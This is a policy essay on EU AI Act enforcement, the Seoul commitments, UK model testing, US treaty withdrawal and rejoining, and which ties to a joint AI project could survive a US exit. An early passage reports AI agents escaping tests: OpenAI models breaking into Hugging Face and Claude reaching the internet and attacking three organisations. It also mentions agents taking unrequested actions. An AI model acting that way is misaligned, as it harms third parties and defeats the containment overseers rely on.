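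The Commission's AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies, describes supervision before August as very cooperative. Mätzler writes that the office now expects developers either to have signed the code or to be complying with its chapters another way.

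The first hard case concerns AI agents that escaped from tests. OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission asked both companies for information in October. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it later wanted more detail on the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and the changes the companies had made since.

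By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations that could open that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Publicly, it said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. The legal basis is uncertain because the Act exempts research, and *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) questioned whether it covers models that escape during testing. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks properly.

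The American signatories have stayed in the code, but it is harder to establish that they have kept its promises. Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI set out in July 2026 how its safety work matches the code. But in an open letter, three European non-profit organisations pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them. For most of the time since signing, the companies also had no reason to fear a fine.

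### The promises made in Seoul

The British and South Korean governments secured the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from 16 companies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more companies joined later. The commitments were not legally binding. Signatories agreed to assess severe risks from their models, decide what level of risk would be intolerable, and publish a safety framework explaining how they would stay below it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below that level.

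By late 2025, twelve of the twenty signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Six had published nothing. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its own devices. The table compares the eleven US signatories' records with their responses to the EU code, counting Google DeepMind under its parent company.

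| Company | Safety framework promised in Seoul | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | Published | Signed in full |
| xAI | Published | Signed one chapter |
| Meta | Published | Declined |
| Magic, Nvidia | Published | Not on the list |
| IBM | Summary of existing practices | Signed in full |
| Inflection AI | Not published | Not on the list |

Nine of the eleven US companies had published a framework, compared with three of the nine from other countries: Naver of South Korea, Cohere of Canada and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. The companies that had not published one included Mistral of France and all three Chinese signatories.

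A home government's hostility cannot explain which companies broke their promise to publish a framework. American companies had the best record of keeping it, even though President Trump had repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements. Mistral and Samsung, whose home governments hosted international AI summits, had not published the kind of framework they promised.

Some companies had more reason than others to do the work of keeping the Seoul promise. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, several developers had begun publishing safety policies in September 2023, eight months before the summit, so the promise added little to what they were already doing. A company with less advanced models or less outside scrutiny could let the promise lapse with few consequences.

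American companies have also been selective about keeping promises to their own government. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 companies on pledges first made under President Biden in 2023. Fifteen got credit for developing tools to identify content made with their own systems, but only five for reporting safety evaluations. The higher scorers tended to be early signatories and members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers. The burden of carrying out a promise can therefore be enough to keep a company from fulfilling it, even when no government objects.

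Publishing a framework is also the easiest part of the Seoul commitments to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) compared successive versions from xAI and Google DeepMind and found that some commitments, including one on having outside experts try to defeat a model's safeguards, had become weaker or vaguer without a clear reason. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy in 2026, after four in the previous two and a half years, according to METR's *Published company policies*. A revision can be an improvement, but other countries can't rely much on limits that a company may rewrite at any time.

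Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a company follows the framework it has published. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that no standardised external audits exist and calls the frameworks' effectiveness uncertain. The American signatories have mostly kept the promise to publish, but it is much harder to know whether they would hold back a valuable model because it crossed one of their own thresholds.

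### Testing in London, by permission of Washington

A foreign government can learn more by testing a model than by reading its developer's safety framework. Britain set up what is now the AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading developers have voluntarily let it test models before release. The developers benefit too, because skilled outsiders find problems in their models. The institute's testers have caught AI agents taking actions nobody had asked for. The institute says that Google DeepMind recently expanded its work with it under a new research memorandum.

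Anthropic bypassed the institute for the first time in September 2026, when it launched Claude Mythos 5.1 but did not send the model to London for testing (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Later that month Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a senior official's explanation: "Because they're American companies". The stated aim was to make sure US systems were secure first.

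Anthropic seems to have complied. It said Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access. The news broke two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched two models of its own. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*, counted this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

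The White House apparently got its way on British testing just by asking Anthropic. The company had good reason to take the request seriously, since the government had blocked it earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, Bloomberg reported. British testing was voluntary, so Anthropic faced no penalty in Britain for refusing it, while defying the White House could have had serious consequences.

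The pause was brief. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) described this as a softer stance on international AI safety work. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change. On 1 December the institute published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for which it tested OpenAI's models with their cyber safeguards disabled, a kind of access ordinary customers do not get.

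The two governments restored the arrangement between them, and there is no sign that the companies resisted the request in the meantime. Narayan was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but he added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

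### When two governments want opposite things

The British institute had no legal right to the models, but the European Commission can now demand access to a model on the EU market. If the White House asked developers to keep a new model from the Commission as well, a company would risk a European fine if it agreed and would risk angering its own government if it refused. The US government could use export controls on AI to make its request binding.

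None of the companies has yet had to make that choice in public. They have enough money at stake in Europe that they might fight such a request in Washington, which they had little reason to do over a voluntary test in London. They could also comply with both sets of rules by not offering the model in Europe, but then Europeans would not have access to it and the Commission would lose its chance to examine it.

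## Whether surviving ties make a country's return easier

The states, universities and companies that stay involved after a withdrawal often hope to bring their country back. A return requires a legal route, a government that decides to take it, and people and information ready for the work that follows. Surviving ties cannot provide the legal route. They may influence the government's decision, but countries have often returned without them. The strongest argument for them is that they help a returning country resume its work sooner and do it better.

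### Thirty days in 2021

President Biden could bring the United States back into the Paris Agreement without the Senate's consent because President Obama had joined it that way. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to consent to a treaty, but Obama treated the Paris Agreement as an executive agreement, which a president can make without that vote. Michael Gerrard, a climate law scholar at Columbia University, told Carbon Brief that Obama justified this by arguing that the agreement imposed no binding legal obligations on the country. The Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, a non-profit, gives the further reason that the agreement elaborates the 1992 UN climate convention, to which the Senate had already consented.

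Biden signed the acceptance of the Paris Agreement on his first day in office, and the United States became a party again 30 days later, as Article 21 provides. No other party had to approve, and US states and cities had no role in the legal process.

Staying in the U.N. climate convention helped the United States rejoin the Paris Agreement. Article 20 of the agreement admits only parties to the convention, and the first Trump administration had remained a party and taken a constructive part in its meetings, according to Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal from the U.N. Framework*.

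This time the government is leaving both, although the United States remains a party to the convention until 27 February 2027. Governments sometimes change their minds during such a waiting period. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026) recounts how Trump threatened in 2018 to leave the Universal Postal Union, but stayed after winning lower costs for the United States. He has shown no sign of doing the same with the climate convention. The new Democratic majorities in Congress will have less than two months to try to stop the exit, and Trump could veto any bill they pass.

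After February 2027, a US president who wants to return to the Paris Agreement will first have to rejoin the UN climate convention, which takes 90 days from depositing the necessary document with the UN. Rejoining the agreement itself would take another 30 days. Nevitt and Patel (2026), in *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?*, therefore think the United States could be back in both within 120 days of a new president taking office in January 2029. American law is a greater obstacle than international law, which would make the process only three months longer than it was in 2021.

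### Does the Senate's consent of 1992 still count?

The Senate consented to the climate convention in 1992 without opposition. Galbraith (2020), in *Rejoining Treaties*, argues that such consent normally survives a withdrawal, so a later president can rely on it to rejoin.

A president could also ask the Senate to vote again, but from 2001 to 2010 it consented to only one treaty that drew any recorded dissent. Another option is to rejoin the convention as an executive agreement, which would raise legal doubts and probably meet resistance in Congress. Galbraith's route avoids both problems, and the argument for it has three parts:

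- The Senate often attaches detailed conditions to its consent, but it does not usually write that the consent expires when the country leaves.
- Presidents already rely on old approvals. The Senate consented to a convention on diplomatic relations in 1965, and President Nixon ratified it in 1972. Presidents have also returned to organisations that the country first joined with the approval of Congress as a whole. Carter rejoined the International Labour Organization in 1980 and George W. Bush rejoined UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, in 2003, both without a new vote.
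- If consent lapsed on withdrawal, a single president could cancel a decision that two-thirds of the Senate had made.

Galbraith presents this only as a presumption. Congress could override the old consent by statute, and two-thirds of the Senate could change it. The route works best for treaties open to any country, since one country cannot revive a two-country treaty unless the other agrees.

Galbraith (2021) concedes in *The President's Authority to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty* that no president has ever rejoined a Senate-approved treaty without a new Senate vote. The question became practical in November 2020, when the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which was designed to make the armed forces of former Cold War opponents more transparent to each other. Arms Control Wonk (2020) described as the "standard analysis" the view that rejoining requires a new two-thirds vote, and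 called Galbraith's view a "provocative alternative".

Rademaker (2021) makes the fullest opposing case in *Are There Shortcuts for the U.S. to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty?*. He reads the Senate's consent as permission to ratify once, and warns of what presidents could do if that permission never expired. In 1955 the Senate approved a treaty to defend Taiwan, which Carter ended in 1979. Under Galbraith's theory, a president acting alone might revive that treaty and commit the country to a possible war with China. Supporters of the theory answer that Congress implicitly cancelled the 1955 consent when it passed a new law on Taiwan in 1979. Rademaker replies that the president would in practice decide whether Congress had done so, because courts tend to avoid such cases. He also asks whether a president could reappoint a former defence secretary by relying on an old confirmation vote.

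Galbraith argues convincingly that appointments are different from treaties, because the Constitution requires a new nomination for each appointment. The reply on presidential power is also persuasive. Presidents already leave treaties without asking the Senate. If they needed its consent again to return, one president could abandon almost every treaty, and later presidents might be unable to restore any of them. The Taiwan example gives the Senate a reason to cancel old consents it no longer supports, but it does not prove that they have lapsed. Rademaker has a stronger argument that nobody had previously thought of consent as reusable. The senators of 1992 had little reason to think they were approving more than one entry.

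Experts disagree about the climate convention in the same way. Oona Hathaway of Yale Law School told Carbon Brief there was a "very strong case" for returning without another Senate vote. Joanna Depledge of the University of Cambridge thinks the Senate would have to vote again and concludes that there is "no way back now". Gerrard pointed out that no court has tested the theory that a new vote is unnecessary.

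A court may never rule on whether Galbraith's route is lawful. In *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty* (Schonhardt, 2026), Gerrard says judges might call the dispute a political question or find that the challenger had no right to sue. Either outcome would leave the president's decision in place, so a president willing to try the route would probably succeed. The same obstacles make it hard for a state to stop the exit. California could argue that climate damage costs it money, but the convention contains no specific duty to cut emissions, so the state would struggle to show what it lost when the country left.

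Opponents of the Paris Agreement have been looking for a way to block a return. The Competitive Enterprise Institute complained in *Trump withdraws from UN Framework Convention; ends illusion we'll always have Paris* that neither of Trump's exits from the agreement had settled how to stop a later president from rejoining. In January 2026, 24 Republican senators introduced the *No Climate Treaties Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would require the Senate's consent to enter or re-enter any international climate agreement and forbid federal spending to carry one out without that consent. According to DiGiacomo-Rapp's *GOP bill would require Senate approval for climate deals* (2026), the sponsors wanted to prevent a future Democratic administration from rejoining. The incoming Democratic majorities are unlikely to pass the bill, but a later Congress could pass something similar, and the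 country could then rejoin only with the Senate's consent, however many governors were committed to the agreement.

### What the coalitions added in 2021

Biden was already committed to rejoining the Paris Agreement when he took office. If the coalitions of states, cities and companies influenced his decision, they did so earlier, by showing Democratic candidates that governors, mayors and some employers would welcome a promise to return. This is plausible, but the coalitions' influence is hard to separate from that of public support, because the voters who elected governors committed to the agreement also helped elect a president who promised to rejoin it.

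The coalitions had more to offer after the decision. On 27 January 2021 Biden ordered the government to start work immediately on a new emissions target, and 85 days later, on 22 April, he announced a cut of 50–52% below 2005 levels by 2030, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. In 2019 the America's Pledge researchers had estimated that strong federal policy, added to greater efforts by states, cities and companies, could bring a cut of 49%. Officials could therefore consult a published analysis to help judge whether a target of about 50% was realistic.

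The similar figures do not prove that Biden's officials used it. Two teams asking how far determined policies could cut emissions by 2030 may well reach similar answers on their own. The coalitions could make an ambitious target more believable, but meeting it depended heavily on the federal government, and Congress had to provide much of the means. In August 2022 Biden signed a law expected to bring nearly $369 billion of investment in clean energy and other climate priorities. The Harvard programme gives a projected cut of about 40% by 2030 with the law, still short of the target, and 30% without it.

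People who move between government and the coalitions can carry experience with them. Gina McCarthy, Biden's White House climate adviser in 2021, now co-chairs America Is All In, and his climate envoy, John Kerry, went to the Antalya summit. Both examples date from after the 2021 return, so they cannot explain it, but such ties might help a future administration that needs staff who know the negotiations.

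The United States also had little to rebuild in 2021, because its absence had been short and its diplomats had kept attending the talks. A president who brought the country back in 2029 would have a harder job. The government failed to submit a mandatory report on US emissions in 2025 and has sent no delegation to the last two climate summits. It has also cancelled $4 billion in pledges to the Green Climate Fund, which supports poorer countries, and is giving up its seat on the fund's board.

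Some of the ties Americans have kept up would therefore be more useful in 2029 than they were in 2021, although none of them can replace the cancelled $4 billion. The University of Maryland's emissions inventory could help a new administration catch up on its reporting, and the scientists whom universities nominated to the IPCC will know its current work. State officials who attended the summits may know their foreign counterparts better than newly appointed diplomats do.

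### Returns without a coalition

The United States has left and rejoined UNESCO twice, without a domestic coalition like the one that supported the Paris Agreement. President Reagan took the country out in the 1980s. George W. Bush brought it back in 2003, after the organisation had cut its budget and overhauled its hiring. According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, he also wanted international support for the Iraq war and the wider "war on terror".

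A change of government cannot fully explain that return. Reagan and Bush were both Republicans, and the Democrat Bill Clinton served two terms between them without rejoining. The organisation's reforms and the events after September 2001 gave Bush reasons to rejoin that Clinton did not have.

The United States' second exit from UNESCO took effect in 2018, under Trump, and Biden reversed it in 2023. His administration recognised improvements in UNESCO's management and finances, and did not want China to gain influence over global standards while the United States was away. A third exit takes effect on 31 December 2026.

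Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement on his first day in office but did not return to UNESCO until his third year. Climate change was a much more prominent issue in his campaign, and the Paris Agreement was easy to rejoin, so the difference in timing doesn't show that the climate coalitions sped up the return.

The United States did not rejoin the Open Skies Treaty under Biden. Common Dreams (2021) reported that his State Department regretted the treaty's decline but would not seek to rejoin because Russia had not come back into compliance. Disarmament groups and Democratic lawmakers in the United States had opposed the exit, but they could not carry on the treaty's work because a city or a university cannot exchange military surveillance flights with Russia.

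| Exit | Ties kept up outside the national government | What changed at home | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, UNESCO, 1980s | No comparable coalition | New presidents from both parties | Return in 2003, under the party that had left |
| Canada, Kyoto Protocol, 2012 | Quebec's carbon market, linked with California's | A new party took power in 2015 | No return, but Canada joined the Paris Agreement |
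| US, UNESCO, 2018 | No comparable coalition | A new party took power in 2021 | Return in 2023 |
| US, Paris Agreement, 2020 | Thousands of states, cities, companies and universities | A new party took power in 2021 | Return within a month |
| US, Open Skies, 2020 | Political support, but no means of carrying on the work | A new party took power in 2021 | No return |

These cases show that a country can return without strong surviving ties, and that a change of government does not always lead to a return. They cannot show whether ties make a return more likely, because the agreements differ in too many other ways. For example, a new treaty was replacing the Kyoto Protocol. Swiss researchers and American fusion scientists both kept up ties until their countries came back, but a wider settlement with the EU made Switzerland's return possible, and ITER had become much cheaper before the United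 States rejoined it.

### About half of leavers come back

A larger set of cases gives a rough idea of what to expect without any special effort. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas collected 488 exits from international organisations since 1914, mainly from news reports. About a fifth were suspensions, in which the other members forced a country out. The other 387 were voluntary withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year worldwide.

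About half of the countries that withdrew later returned to the same organisation. The Netherlands left the International Whaling Commission in 1959, returned in 1962 after reforms, left again in 1970 and returned in 1977. Iceland was out of the commission from 1992 to 2002. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas attribute such returns to changes in the organisation, changes in domestic politics, or a country realising that it had overestimated its bargaining power. They see most withdrawals as attempts to bargain for reform, so a government may leave expecting to return.

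If half of all countries that leave come back anyway, a single return is weak evidence that surviving ties helped, even if it followed a campaign by states and cities. But the research does not show that ties are useless, because it was not designed to measure them. Some of the countries that returned may have had scientists, companies or officials who stayed in contact throughout.

The figure of one half also needs care when applied to the United States and climate agreements. The data cover formal organisations with at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings, so they may be a poor guide to a treaty like the Paris Agreement. Countries that left recently have had little time to return, so the share that eventually comes back could be higher than half. No country has left the climate convention before, so nobody knows how often countries would return to it.

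### The rival explanation

A sceptic can explain the United States' return to the Paris Agreement in 2021 without mentioning the coalitions. Trump had withdrawn the country, and voters replaced him with Biden, who had promised to rejoin and did. On this view, surviving ties affect at most how quickly a returning country can make a credible pledge and how well it performs afterwards.

The evidence fits the sceptic's view better than the claim that ties bring countries back, but the UNESCO and Open Skies cases show that the sceptic's view needs refining. A new government returns when it sees a reason to, such as reforms in the organisation, a rival's growing influence or demand from its own supporters. Surviving ties could be another reason. A president may find it easier to rejoin a project in which American universities and companies are already active, because they can explain what the country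 is losing and will thank the president for restoring it. Public support may also produce both the ties and the return, which would make the ties look effective even if they had no influence.

Ties might also affect how other members receive a returning country. In *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) argue that leaving should damage a country's reputation and its cooperation with others, because joining was supposed to bind it to its promises. Good Authority's *Exiting an international organization* adds that either side often sets conditions for re-entry. Members might ask less of a country whose laboratories and local governments had kept doing their share. But Kerry said in Antalya that others would welcome the United States back provided there was "no arrogance" and "a readiness to work" (Gelles and Friedman, 2026, *The U.S. Quit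 Global Climate Talks*). Meeting those conditions depends on how the next administration behaves.

Members also have to consider whether a returning country will stay. Al-Monitor's *US lawmakers will go to UN climate talks in Turkey* (2026) reports that Representative Casten warned against naivety before the summit, because the United States had never ratified the Kyoto Protocol and had left the Paris Agreement twice. A quick return does not reassure them. Galbraith acknowledges that a president's power to rejoin alone would let the country repeatedly join and leave treaties. Congress could do more for the country's credibility by restricting future exits, as it did for NATO in its defence law for 2024. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *New Book on Historical Gloss and Foreign Affairs, Part III*, Bradley considers such limits constitutional but notes that the executive branch's lawyers have disagreed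 in recent years.

### Evidence that could settle it

Researchers could extend the data on exits by recording, for each year a country was outside an organisation, whether its government had changed, whether the organisation had reformed, how hard it was to rejoin and which ties survived. They would have to measure ties at the time of the exit, since people may revive old contacts once they expect a return. The data would also have to include countries that never came back.

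Suppose new governments rejoined in 30 of 100 cases where few ties had survived. If they also rejoined in about 30 of 100 otherwise similar cases where many ties had survived, the sceptic would be right that ties do not affect the decision to return. If they rejoined in 50, that would suggest ties do affect it, provided the agreements had been about equally popular at home. Testing whether ties make a return faster or better requires separate measures, such as how many days a returning country takes to submit a new target, whether its first reports are on time, and whether it is still a member after the next change of government.

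Drafts of the April 2021 target, the papers of Biden's transition team and interviews with the officials involved could answer part of the question for the United States. These sources would show whose modelling the officials used and whether they could have met the deadline without it.

The January 2026 memorandum also allows a useful comparison, because one president ordered withdrawal from 66 bodies on the same day. Universities have kept Americans active in the IPCC, and states and cities still attend the climate summits. The International Tropical Timber Organization and the International Lead and Zinc Study Group, which are also on the list, have no such support from governors and mayors. If a new president takes office in 2029 and wants to rejoin some of the 66, researchers could see whether the United States returns first to those with more surviving ties. It would probably return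 early to the climate bodies anyway, because they matter more to voters. To separate the two effects, researchers should rank the 66 by importance now, before anyone knows which ones the United States will rejoin.

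## Which ties to a joint AI project could survive a withdrawal

If the United States left a joint AI project, American researchers could probably keep giving it advice and published research, as they do for the IPCC. Computing power and access to the newest models would be much harder to keep, because American companies hold most of both and the US government has several ways to stop them from sharing. It could withdraw its own national laboratories even more easily.

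Nobody has fully built a joint AI project, so no country has ever left one. The evidence has to come from proposals for such projects, from earlier breaks in international cooperation on climate, health and physics, and from two international assessments of AI that American experts have worked on without their government's support.

### From shared research to a single world developer

The least demanding proposal is a joint safety research project. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggests bringing leading researchers together, on the model of CERN and ITER, to make advanced AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. The project would have its own engineers and computing power but would depend on AI companies for access to their models. Governments run CERN and ITER, but this project could also include companies and non-profit groups. An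 American university that had joined in its own right might therefore stay after the US government withdrew.

Ho and colleagues also describe a shared developer, the Frontier AI Collaborative. Governments and companies would together buy or build advanced AI and distribute it to countries that lack it, much as Gavi does with vaccines. The Collaborative could get its technology by contract, so companies from a departing country might remain suppliers. But a general-purpose system that helps a hospital may also help an attacker, so the Collaborative might have to exclude some states altogether.

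*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that only one institution in the world develop advanced AI. Members would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computation and restrict exports of AI chips to countries outside the consortium. Staff would work in separate compartments, face prison for leaks, and promise not to join similar projects later. If the United States left, its companies would be outside the ban, and the consortium could hardly go on sharing secrets with them. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that goes further, the remaining members would cut ties on purpose. A departing country would give twelve months' notice and use that time to help inspectors remove its large chip clusters.

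Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (January 2026) proposes a US-led project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation. The project would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and house half of the computing power. Eight other founding countries, including Britain, Japan and Germany, would share 15% of the equity. Companies could buy shares but not vote. Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, which would carry out the largest training runs.

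*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes the reverse: a joint developer without the United States or China. Its members, mid-sized AI countries that the paper calls "bridge powers", would pool computing power, researchers and data to build models close to the best in the world.

So far, governments have started much smaller efforts. Canada and Germany launched a technology alliance in February 2026 and named safety research at LawZero, a Canadian non-profit organisation, as possible joint work (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The EU launched a Frontier AI Initiative in November 2025 (European Commission, *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*). In June 2026 it chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source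 model in the EU's 24 official languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026). In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host in Shanghai (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, 2026).

The United States is not part of the Canadian-German alliance or the European model, so it cannot withdraw from either. Both may still depend on American companies for chips, and a hostile government in Washington could cut off that supply.

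### What a project would need

A joint project that both built and studied advanced models would need six things:

- Money. Abecassis and colleagues project that the cost of a single leading training run will rise from about $0.5 billion in 2025 to $6.6 billion in 2028.
- Computing power, which comes mostly from specialised chips in large data centres. The United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU 5%, on the same authors' figures.
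- Model weights, the trained numbers that make up a model. Anyone who has a copy and enough chips can run the model without asking its developer.
- Staff, above all the fairly small number of people who have trained or tested the largest models.
- Data. Most of what developers train on is public, but companies own much of the expensive material that experts have labelled for them.
- Access for testing. A developer can let outsiders question a model over a remote connection and keep the weights to itself.

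Some kinds of research require more access to a model than others. Ho and colleagues point out that outsiders can design tests and look for dangerous behaviour remotely. Researchers who study a model's inner workings need the weights, but they may not need those of the latest and most sensitive model. They could use an older model, or one whose developer has published the weights. A government cannot recall copies that are already on computers in other countries.

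A safety project could therefore lose a great deal in a withdrawal and still do useful work, but a project that trained models to compete with the best could do much less with what remained.

### States and their universities

A few US states are building public computing centres for research. New York's Empire AI, a centre at the University at Buffalo that a group of universities shares, began with more than $400 million in public and private money. California's CalCompute is still a plan. A 2025 state law provides for a group to design a public computing cluster, preferably within the University of California, and to report by January 2027, but only if the state budget funds the work.

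Neither could replace federal or company computing. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the hardware for the leading AI cluster in 2025 cost $3 billion, about seven times Empire AI's initial funding, which also has to cover much more than chips. But a state machine would be large enough for academic work on published models, including research into how they work internally. New York could give a foreign safety project some computing time, and its universities could supply people who know how to use it.

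The law on state agreements probably allows a U.S. state to keep research ties to a joint AI project. California's 2026 memorandum with Britain already covers AI research and has drawn no lawsuit. A state that promised to share advanced chips or secret models would be in a weaker legal position, because the federal government has an express policy and strong security interests in that area.

The federal government is also trying to override state AI laws. A budget bill would have banned their enforcement for ten years, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. In the same order, he told officials drafting a national law not to override state laws on states' own use of AI or on computing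 infrastructure, apart from permits.

The federal campaign targets states as regulators, so a state that only lends out its own computer gives it little to attack. A state law requiring developers to send their safety tests to a foreign project would be a much easier target.

Universities are more exposed because most depend heavily on federal research grants and their foreign researchers need federal visas. Open publication protects them best, because US export rules generally do not cover published information or basic research that scientists intend to publish. A professor in Berkeley could probably keep working with a joint project on a paper that will be openly published, but might need a licence to help it with an unpublished method for training a powerful model.

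### National laboratories

The US Department of Energy owns 17 national laboratories, and contractors run all but one. The laboratories have some of the world's fastest supercomputers, including Frontier at Oak Ridge and El Capitan at Livermore. They also employ weapons scientists who can judge whether a model's answers would help somebody build a nuclear bomb. A university cannot make that judgment because the knowledge it requires is secret.

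All this makes a laboratory an attractive partner, but its ties are also the easiest for a withdrawing government to cut. The Energy Department must approve a laboratory's research agreements with foreign partners, sets the rules for foreign visitors and official travel abroad, and pays the contractor that runs the laboratory. The energy secretary could end a laboratory's part in a joint AI project by instructing the contractor, without needing a new law or having to persuade a judge, as the government must when it challenges a state.

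The contractor's legal separation from the government offers little protection, as the recall of contractors from the WHO showed. But the DIII-D fusion machine in San Diego kept producing results useful to ITER while the United States was out of the project, because the government allowed it. A laboratory could therefore be the best surviving tie or the first to go, depending on the president.

Government testing would end the same way. According to Tanner and colleagues, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, signed agreements in May 2026 to test unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. If its staff had been sharing methods or results with a joint project, a withdrawal order would bind them directly.

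### Companies and export controls

American companies could contribute more to a joint project than all the states and universities combined. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* expects capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $700 billion in 2026, much of it for AI, and concludes that no coalition of mid-sized countries could match it. The companies also have the strongest models. As with the EU's code of practice, they would probably keep a foreign tie if it brought them customers or useful test results.

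Export controls are the government's main means of stopping these ties. Under the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends listed goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. The rules also cover "deemed exports", so if a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Canadian employee, the law treats this as an export to Canada even though the technology stays in the United States. This rule does not apply to permanent residents of the United States, but it would apply to a visiting scientist sent by the joint project. Deliberate violations can bring up to 20 years in prison.

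The Biden administration tried to apply these controls to model weights in January 2025, with a rule that would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May, before companies had to comply. The department may not need a general rule, however, because it can tell a single company by letter that a particular export needs a licence, as it did in 2022 with Nvidia's best AI chips for China. The government's temporary block in 2026 on Anthropic's releases to foreign nationals suggests how quickly it could act against a joint project.

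Export controls can also reach Americans who work abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred US citizens and residents, wherever they lived, from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence, and some companies quickly took American engineers off the work. The government could use the same legal method to restrict Americans' work on a joint AI project in an allied country, though that would be far more provocative.

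Federal contracts give the government a second way to pressure companies. Tanner and colleagues report that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. That dispute was not about foreign partners, but it shows that the government is willing to use its purchases to change a company's policy. A company with large federal contracts would have to weigh the risk of losing them against whatever it gained from the joint project.

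In an extreme case, the government might commandeer the companies' computing capacity. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) explains that the Defense Production Act lets the president make companies accept contracts needed for national defence and control the distribution of essential supplies. Read literally, the act might allow a government project to take so much computing power that nobody else could train a leading model. Whether that would work without approval from Congress or the courts is contested.

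Companies still do not need permission for every foreign contact. An executive order of June 2026 asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to some new models before release, but compliance is voluntary and the order expressly rules out a licensing system. A company could therefore share a model with a foreign project until the government objected. The White House's request in September 2026 to hold new models back from British testers suggests that an objection alone might be enough to stop the sharing.

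### Americans on two international AI panels

On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed 40 experts to a scientific panel on AI. The United States demanded a recorded vote and lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay voting with it. The Republic reported that American allies in Europe and Asia voted for the appointments. The US representative called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

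IISD's *UN Secretary-General proposes experts to serve on scientific panel on AI* nonetheless lists two of the 40 experts for the United States. Panel members serve in a personal capacity until February 2029, so they do not need a government's mandate. There is no public sign that the US government has tried to make the two Americans resign. The panel presented its first report in July at a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva. The US government had opposed the panel but sent a White House adviser to the meeting because it still wanted to be heard in the discussion of the findings.

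Something similar happened with the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts help to produce. The US government backed the first edition in 2025. It commented on drafts of the second, published in February 2026, but declined to back it, according to the report's chair, Yoshua Bengio. Thirty other countries and international organisations backed it. American academics stayed involved, and the contributors listed by APO, an Australian research library, include Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Edward Felten of Princeton.

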